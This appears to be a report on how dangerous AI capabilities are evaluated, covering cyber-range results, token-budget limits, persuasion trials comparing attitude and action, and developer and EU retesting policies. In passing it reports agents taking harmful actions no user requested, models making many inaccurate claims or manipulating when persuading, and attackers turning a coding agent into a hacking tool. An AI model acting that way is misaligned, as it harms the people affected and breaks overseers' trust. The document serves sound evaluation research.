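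AISI has since built harder networks. One of them, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted route for an attacker. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The proxy therefore went from showing almost no danger in one model to giving nearly the highest possible result for its successor, with no intermediate result to warn evaluators.

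### Tests with a fixed budget

An agent can keep working as long as someone pays for it. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) it may use on a task. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its short tasks to keep results comparable over time, and says the limit understates what models can do.

Such limits are becoming more misleading with each generation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models from 2025 and 2026 on seven benchmarks with unusually large budgets. (Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to during training.) The models could also submit an answer, revise it and submit again. For six of the benchmarks, the researchers distinguished three ways in which a newer model could improve:

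- It could solve tasks that older models couldn't. This happened on all six benchmarks, and on the capture-the-flag challenges the gains were largest for the hardest tasks.
- It could solve a task more consistently over repeated attempts. This happened on five of the six.
- It could use fewer tokens to solve a task. This happened on four, including the capture-the-flag challenges.

On the capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but a much larger budget than usual added almost nothing on medical questions.

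Suppose an old agent solves 20% of a set of tasks with a small budget and 25% with a large one, while its successor solves 30% and 80%. A test with the small budget would show a gain of 10 points, but the gain with the large budget is 55 points. The error would grow if each generation made better use of a large budget than the last.

Real examples can be just as extreme. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, the length of hacking task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy. A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through. The run cost only $168, so an ordinary criminal could afford the token budget that a cautious evaluator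 needs to test.

Human trials also have fixed time limits. RAND's participants had eight hours for their challenges, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. If researchers gave people that model and ended the trial after eight hours, many would fail at a task that the agent could have finished overnight.

A low score with a small budget is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, although a high score is still good reason for concern. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a wide range of budgets. Results at the largest budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do, and those at the smallest show what almost anyone could do. Evaluators should also check whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. If it is, the score is only a lower bound on the agent's ability.

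These findings may apply less to biology. In the cyber tests, the models received immediate feedback on whether they had succeeded, so they could change approach after a failure. On a set of difficult expert questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points without it. An agent planning laboratory work may have to wait days for an experiment to show whether its plan worked, and extra computing power can't shorten that wait.

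### Practice networks and real ones

Success on a practice network may also predict real harm poorly. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off a security alert. The agent also starts with network access, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI says it can't tell from its results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy answers only part of this objection. Its computers have automated protection, but nobody responds to an attack. Help Net Security lists further limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one important Windows security feature, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than intended. The network had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations use. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive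 Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Defenders could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time on an undefended network. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, its success rate falls to about 12%. If the agent needs two tries at each step, each with the same risk of discovery, the rate falls to about 2%. Retrying helps agents succeed on practice networks but could get them caught on real ones. A newer agent that needs fewer tries would gain more on a defended network than on an undefended one, so the relation between test results and real harm could change again.

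Sceptics also point to what has happened since these models appeared. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is weak evidence about what a model can do, because public models have safeguards and attackers need time to adopt new tools. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. But curl is some of the best-tested code in the world, and finding flaws in it is much harder than attacking a company that has neglected its updates.

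Criminals and other attackers have begun to use agents. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes a campaign in which attackers turned Claude Code into a partly autonomous hacking agent. Anthropic found that the share of medium- or high-risk actors among those using AI for cyber operations rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. It also found that the most sophisticated groups are no longer the only ones able to work across every stage of an attack. These reports show that agents contribute to real attacks, but not how many of the attacks would have succeeded without them. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues think may offset some of the danger.

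The tests still matter despite this objection, because an agent that can take over an undefended network is a danger to organisations with poor defences, whatever it could do against a good security team. But the objection does mean we can't treat a 60% success rate in a test as a 60% chance of success against a real target.

Researchers could eventually check cyber proxies, unlike biological ones, against the target harm, because real cyberattacks are frequent and leave records. Aguirre and colleagues want AI companies and security analysts to build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity online. With such data, researchers could test whether attacks become more frequent or more damaging after models improve on practice networks. They would still have to account for changes in defences and for undetected attacks.

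### Harm that no user intended

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) also acknowledges that agents took harmful actions in 2026 that no user had asked for, some against real people. No measure of user uplift covers this kind of harm, because uplift concerns people's goals and here nobody had the harmful goal. A system with an uplift ratio of 1 on every dangerous task could still cause it.

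Adding an AI-alone condition doesn't solve the problem, because evaluators in that condition tell the agent to carry out the attack. They learn whether it can, but not whether it would do something similar during a harmless task. To learn that, they need a separate measure, such as the share of ordinary runs in which the agent does something harmful. Even a very low rate could matter. If one run in 100,000 caused harm and people started ten million runs a day, about 100 runs a day would cause harm. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 runs with no harmful actions.

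## Persuasion: attitude change as a proxy for behaviour

People fear that persuasive AI will change actions, such as votes, payments to fraudsters or support for a violent movement. Most trials instead measure attitude change, often on a scale from 0 to 100. If agreement with a statement averages 62 after a persuasive conversation and 52 after a conversation on a neutral topic, the persuasive effect is 10 points.

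In persuasion, the persuader gains the uplift, for example a political campaign, rather than the person talking with the chatbot. An uplift ratio therefore compares the AI's effect with that of the persuader's other options, such as hiring canvassers.

Researchers can't ethically swing an election to test a model, but they can invite people to sign a real petition or give away some of their own money. This lets them check attitude change against real behaviour, which isn't possible in biology. These actions are still a stand-in for something more serious. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), which compared chatbots with different personalities, describes the amount donated as a proxy for persuasion.

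### What makes a model change attitudes

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and AISI, has led three large sets of experiments. In the earliest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

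Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points although they were probably the same size.

Outsiders can also make a model more persuasive after its release. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's.

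The number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of attitude change. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The claims were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Evaluators could count claims in transcripts as an easy proxy for attitude change, but that would be useful only if attitude change predicted what people do.

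### AI against trained human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, and most returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them. In the table, the uplift ratio is the AI's effect divided by the human effect.

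| Human persuaders | Outcome | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | Attitude | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Attitude | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | Attitude | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Attitude | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Professional canvassers | Attitude | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
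| Professional canvassers | Donation | 6.6 | 14.7 | 3.2 |

The AI's lead in attitude change seems to have come from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

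For the donation experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Attitude change would have correctly predicted that AI would beat the canvassers, but it would have understated the uplift as 1.9 instead of 3.2. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. The donation experiment used only the researchers' most persuasive model and told it to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had previously worked for changing actions. The estimate of the canvassers' effect on donations is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

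### Whether attitude effects predict actions

The best test of the proxy comes from two experiments that measured attitudes and actions in the same people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from UK adults. A model tried to persuade each participant in the treatment groups to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons or pig welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

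On average, the conversations increased both support for the petitions and the rate of signing, which rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. An evaluator who raised an alarm based on the change in attitudes would have been right.

The size of the attitude effect, however, was a poor predictor of the size of the effect on signing. Across the first experiment's 15 treatment conditions (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. These correlations correspond to R² values of about 0.003 and 0.03, whereas medical researchers often want at least 0.65 from a surrogate.

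These correlations come from few data points. The usual formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderately useful relation is still possible. Each condition in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, and random error in the measured effects would tend to hide a real correlation.

The comparison of strategies is more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings normally vary). But the model raised signing by 12 points with this instruction and by 13 without it. In the second experiment, the same instruction was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A count of factual claims would therefore have been a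 good proxy for attitude change but a poor one for action.

Some of the other strategies had no significant effect on support for the petition, yet all eight increased signing by at least 16 points. Evaluators who measured only attitudes could have judged those strategies harmless. Most of the effect on signing didn't pass through the measured attitude, so this is a bypass effect in real data.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest an explanation familiar to political scientists, that persuading people is different from mobilising them. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already had. In a hypothetical group of 100 opponents and 100 supporters, a conversation that moves every opponent from 20 to 40 on the agreement scale raises the group's average by 10 points, but nobody signs because the opponents still disagree.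 A conversation that changes no ratings but gets 40 supporters to sign raises the signing rate by 20 points.

It is still unknown whether the relation between attitudes and actions differs between models. The correlation in the first experiment combines all five models, and three kinds of instruction per model are too few to fit a separate line for each model. The larger effect on signing in the second experiment cannot be attributed to newer models, because the researchers also changed some of the petitions and most of the instructions. They could settle the question by giving an old and a new model the same strategies and measuring both attitudes and actions. This would be far easier than repeating the 2025 laboratory trial, since the first petition experiment gathered its 8,000 responses in six days.

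The relation between attitude change and behaviour seems to vary with the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while a control group read one-sided information cards. Participants could then act on their views in two ways, one of which cost them part of their bonus.

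| Subject | More belief change than with cards? | More people took the free action? | More people paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes (signed a petition) | No (donation) |
| Investment | Yes | No (asked for an adviser) | Yes (invested their bonus) |
| Food supplement | Only when told to manipulate | No (asked for an adviser) | No (bought a trial supply) |

"No" means the researchers found no significant difference, so they may have missed small effects. The petitions, funds and supplements were also invented, although participants didn't know that until afterwards. Even so, an evaluator who had concluded from the investment task that belief change comes with a willingness to pay would have been wrong about donations.

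Akbulut and colleagues also checked a proxy that doesn't require measuring people, the share of a model's replies that contain manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, telling the model to manipulate raised that share from 8.8% to 30.3%, but participants were no more likely to change their beliefs or act. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

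### From single messages to repeated contact

Early studies of AI persuasion mostly used single messages. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations changed attitudes more than a 200-word message from the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Evaluators who had tested only messages would have underestimated how much the same models could change attitudes in conversation. The comparison covered only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether conversation has the same advantage in changing behaviour.

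A system with memory would know more about its user. In the nearest test, of personalisation, the researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions details such as age and political party. This added only 0.4 points. But a few facts at the start of one conversation are a weak substitute for months of shared history, during which people might come to trust the system. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, expect chatbots to become more persuasive in this way, though they studied only single conversations.

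Repeated contact matters because the effects fade. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A system that contacted people every month might sustain or increase the effect, or people might grow tired of it. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults over four rounds, could help test this for attitudes.

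None of these experiments tested voice. If the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it delivers, voice might reduce its uplift over human persuaders. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, while coached debaters wrote fewer than 300. A person speaking at 150 words a minute could say 1,900 words in 13 minutes, although few people could include as many facts. But a friendly voice might help with mobilisation, where information seems to matter less.

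The trials also didn't test systems that find people and start conversations with them. The researchers recruited and paid participants, so the experiments measured what happens once someone is talking with the AI.

### Exposure and persuasive strength

Some researchers think getting people's attention is the main limit on AI persuasion. In the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin, who worked on all three sets of experiments with Hackenburg, argues that exposure varies far more than persuasive strength. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. If so, a rise from 9 to 16 points in a laboratory matters less than whether people outside the laboratory want to talk with the chatbot.

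In two survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk with it. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. Across several recruitment methods, they estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. However, they conclude that video advertisements are much easier to scale up.

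The estimate for chatbots is probably too favourable. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its survey effect in the real world, the lowest figure from the 12 experts they consulted, while a chatbot would keep all of it. With the experts' median of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Both estimates also depend on the proxy, because they count anyone who changed their mind about college fees for immigrants as a "persuaded voter", and nobody checked how those people voted.

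The main reply to the exposure objection is that people already talk with AI. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of those conversations are about politics. A developer that wanted to influence its users wouldn't have to pay for their attention. Political campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with the public. These examples show that some actors can reach people cheaply, but not that people will stay in persuasive conversations as long as those in the attitude experiments, which had a median length of 14 minutes.

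Exposure is also the factor that a new type of model could change most. If a chatbot persuades 10% of the people who talk with it, and a campaign gets 1,000 people to do so, it persuades 100 people. An agent that persuades only 5% but finds and contacts enough people to hold 100,000 conversations persuades 5,000. The agent would look half as dangerous as the chatbot on the usual attitude test.

Evaluators could measure this part separately by giving an agent a fixed budget and a harmless cause, such as reminding people to register for a library card, and counting how many people reply and how many then register. Chen and colleagues used advertisements to run a simple version of the first half of this test, with humans doing the recruiting.

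## When developers and regulators require new evidence

AI companies release models faster than researchers can run uplift trials, so a developer about to release a model usually has trial results only for older ones. It can run new trials, argue that the old results still apply, or assume that the new model provides dangerous uplift and add safeguards. Company policies and the EU's rules for advanced models leave much of this choice to the developer.

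### Three policies for retesting

The simplest policy is to repeat the trials for every new model. Nobody then has to judge whether a model is different enough to need testing, a judgement often made by people who work for a company that wants to release the model. Earlier results can also be a poor guide, as AISI found with its Zero Energy network. Regular trials would also supply the data that regression forecasts of uplift need.

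However, testing every model leaves fewer participants for each trial. A developer that recruits 500 people a year and releases five models can run five trials with 50 people in each group, or one trial with 250 in each. The margin of error in each small trial would be more than twice as large. Frequent testing can also lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a three-month interval for reassessing models. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026) also reports in a version history that one round finished three days late, which gave the evaluators time to get better performance out of the model. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024. A laboratory trial with novices takes much longer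 to organise than most of the tests used in those reassessments.

A second policy is to repeat trials only when a model changes in a way the developer named in advance, such as becoming an agent or gaining image input. This spends the testing budget where old evidence is most likely to fail. RAND's novices got little help from chatbots on hacking challenges that a coding agent later solved in under an hour, and a rule requiring new tests for agents would have covered that case. An auditor can also check whether a company followed such a rule. However, the list may omit an important change. A chat assistant can become much better at diagnosing failed experiments without gaining any new feature, and its users can turn it into an agent after release.

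The third policy is to apply old evidence where it still holds and assume the worse case where it doesn't. Suppose a trial found little uplift from a chat assistant, and its developer then adds biological design tools. The developer would protect the new version as if it gave dangerous uplift until evidence showed otherwise. This avoids waiting for a new trial, which has little point if the developer would apply the same safeguards whatever the result. But without a trial, nobody would learn if the safeguards were unnecessary, so biologists might lose access to a harmless tool for years. The policy also depends on safeguards that work. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), users can remove the safeguards, so the only real precaution is not to publish the weights.

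A developer could add a safety margin to the old result instead of assuming the worst. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level, measured by how far developers could scale the model up. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't advanced enough to predict confidently how large a buffer was needed.

### When a new trial is worth its cost

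A simple inequality shows when a developer should run a new trial before release:

p × d × L > C

A new trial is worthwhile if p × d × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the new model is more dangerous than the old evidence suggests, d is the chance that the trial would detect this, L is the expected harm that the developer would then prevent, and C is the cost of the trial, including any delay. If p is 2%, d is 80% and C is $5 million, the trial is worthwhile when L is more than about $310 million. If releasing the dangerous model carried a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, L would be $1 billion, and the developer should run the trial.

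Delay can reverse this conclusion. If waiting for the result costs another $100 million in lost sales and useful research, L has to exceed $6.6 billion to justify running the trial first. The developer might do better to release the model with strong safeguards, run the trial afterwards and relax the safeguards if the result is reassuring. These numbers are invented, p is especially hard to estimate, and the calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms. But it shows why a small trial that causes a long delay is a poor investment, since d is low and C is high.

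Concluding that a model is safe takes better evidence than flagging a possible danger, so reassuring results need to be updated more urgently than worrying ones. A developer that found dangerous uplift in an old model can usually assume that a more capable successor is dangerous too.

### Company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written policies for assessing severe risks, but none promises a new human uplift trial for every model.

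Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release. The report covers all the models it has released and some that it uses internally. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. An agent built from an existing model would therefore need a separate analysis only if Anthropic judged it significantly more capable.

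The policy gives no numerical test for "significantly". The 2024 version required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the scale of training) or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. That rule was easier to check, but a developer can give a model new tools without crossing either limit.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. It stopped relying on predefined tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or lead to unnecessary caution. Without predefined tests, evaluators can replace a saturated benchmark, but a company can also more easily choose its evidence after seeing the results.

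Old trials can also become less relevant when a company needs to answer a different question. Anthropic's first threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The company already applies safeguards designed for that threshold and plans to keep them at least as strong. The next threshold concerns well-funded teams that could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop new kinds of weapon. A trial in which novices grow cells provides little evidence about whether a model could replace such a specialist.

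Anthropic has come close to the third policy for a different risk, AI systems that automate AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

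The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is closer to a policy of retesting after specified changes. It covers new or updated products that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability and major new features that make an earlier assessment inapplicable. OpenAI relies mainly on automated tests that it can run often, and uses slower expert or laboratory studies as a further check. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

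These policies can change as quickly as the models. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025) listed those versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued five more versions.

### The EU test for comparable models

The EU has a more explicit test for relying on an earlier assessment, set out in a code of practice that companies can follow to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

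The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the EU market. The company needn't repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The Code lists human uplift studies as one example of an evaluation method, alongside question sets, benchmarks and simulations, so a company can choose other methods. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but the laboratory work alone took eight weeks in the 2025 novice trial.

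A company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is separate for each kind of risk, so a model could qualify for manipulation and fail for cyber attacks. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

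- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Negligible differences don't count, and neither do small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences between the models, for example in their capabilities, access to tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and no other good reason to think the risk has increased.

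New tools or greater autonomy disqualify a model only if they could foreseeably make the particular risk materially worse. Samwald and colleagues list both, along with image processing, as possible sources of risk, so the company has to consider them. Adding a calculator to a chatbot probably wouldn't increase the risk of manipulation. Turning the chatbot into a coding agent should disqualify it where the risk is cyber attacks, because a coding agent easily solved RAND's challenges. Image input is harder to judge for biological risk, because no trial has isolated its effect on novices.

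The benchmark condition offers limited protection, because one model can be much more dangerous than another even if they score equally on a saturated benchmark or on a test of a single stage. Detecting such a difference would then depend on the other two conditions, which rely on what the company knows and foresees. However, the company must justify its claim in a report to the EU's AI Office and allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty. The Code's general rules for evaluations also require it to test models with tools and software equivalent to those it expects people to use.

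A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk, and its developer needn't give independent evaluators free access for monitoring after release. The developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company that wrongly judges a model to be comparable therefore loses some of the people most likely to notice the mistake. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped, by which time it may already have released a successor.

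Another provision could make retesting more predictable. Samwald and colleagues require a company to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable would no longer hold. A developer could write, for example, that its biological assessment applies only while the model can't operate laboratory robots. Connecting the model to a robot would then clearly call for new evidence.

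### How companies have handled new models

In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The system could browse the web, run code and complete tasks with little supervision. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give novices this help, but it applied the corresponding safeguards. The evidence it published came mainly from question sets and expert testing, so the size of the uplift for novices remained unknown. The following month, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same way.

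Anthropic has been more willing to repeat trials with people, as it did for virology protocols, but it hasn't fully assessed every release. In August 2025 it decided that Claude Opus 4.1 was too similar to Opus 4 to require a full assessment, so it kept the same level of safeguards and ran a shorter, mostly automated set of tests. SecureBio's pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol likewise measured what the model could do by itself, not how much of that ability a novice would gain by using it.

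Companies can't always reuse each other's evidence, because some of it never becomes public. Three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers were not expected to be published, because of commercial or security concerns.

### Amazon's fixed criteria

Amazon's study of a pre-release model, published in July 2026, illustrates the effort a large trial requires. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 participants. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether its author had used the model.

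One group of participants planned with the model and another without it. A third group planned without it on the first day, then used it to revise their plans on the second, so the researchers could measure how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

Gupta and colleagues set their criteria before collecting data. They counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by at least 10% of the scale and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Setting the criteria in advance kept Amazon from lowering its standard after seeing the results and let it use the same standard when it retested the model with new safeguards.

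These criteria are better for showing that a model provides material uplift than for ruling it out, because a study could miss a substantial effect. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the model's true effect is to add 10 points to new plans. With 45 people using the model and 90 working without it, a single test would find a significant difference about 78% of the time. Correcting for 20 comparisons lowers that to about 39%, and the criteria also require an improvement in the revised plans.

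One of the secondary criteria had already stopped distinguishing between the kinds of weapon. The model met it if experts rated at least 10% of its instructions as expert-level, and it did so in all four domains, with shares from 19% to 69%. Gupta and colleagues expect that evaluators will have to recalibrate scoring rules and thresholds as models improve. Evaluators who do so will have to re-mark some old plans under the new rules to compare the generations.

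### Bridging studies

Drug regulators have an option between requiring a full new trial and requiring none. When a company wants to sell a drug in a new region, differences in genes, diet or medical practice could change the drug's effects. Under a 1998 international guideline, regulators can ask for a bridging study, a small additional study to show whether the foreign results apply there.

Vaccine researchers use the same idea for new age groups. In 2021 Pfizer compared antibody levels in vaccinated children aged 5 to 11 with those in people aged 16 to 25, for whom it already had evidence of protection. The researchers had decided beforehand that the ratio of the children's levels to the older group's must have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.67. The ratio was 1.04, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.18. Antibody levels are a surrogate for protection, so the comparison assumed that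 the same level would protect children equally well. The trial also counted Covid-19 cases, which the vaccine reduced by about 91%.

In an AI bridging study, researchers would randomly give participants either a new model or an old one that had already been through a full trial. Both groups would do the same tasks as in that trial, with the same time limit and marking rules. Before starting, the researchers would state a margin, the largest increase in success they would accept. They would apply the old trial's result to the new model only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase was below that margin.

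The sample size limits what such a study can rule out. Suppose 20% of people succeed in each group, so the new model appears to be no better than the old one. With n people per group, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

0 ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n)

| People per group | Largest increase still possible (points) | Success rate with new model if so (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 42 |
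| 50 | 16 | 36 |
| 100 | 11 | 31 |
| 250 | 7 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 23.5 |

If 20% of people succeed in each group of 50, researchers still can't rule out that the new model raises the success rate to 36%. Two equally good models will rarely produce identical results, so the study also has to be large enough to allow for chance differences. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point increase when the models are equally good, researchers would need about 250 people per group.

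The margin has to suit the task. In the 2025 laboratory trial, about 5% of people with LLMs completed the core sequence, so a 10-point increase would triple the success rate. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 300 people per group, almost four times as many as in that trial. Studies of written plans need fewer people because graders can give partial credit. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 63 people per group are enough for a 10-point margin. A small bridging study is therefore more practical for planning tasks than for laboratory work, although plans are further from the target harm.

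Several bridging studies in a row can also miss a gradual increase. If each model is allowed to be up to 10 points better than its predecessor, success could rise by 50 points over five generations while every model passes. Medical statisticians call a similar problem "biocreep". Researchers can avoid it by comparing every new model with the same earlier model, if the developer keeps that model available.

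A bridging study also assumes that success on the task means the same thing for both models. If the new model is an agent that takes over later steps, researchers would have to test those steps too. If the original trial never measured them, there is no earlier result for those steps to apply to the new model.
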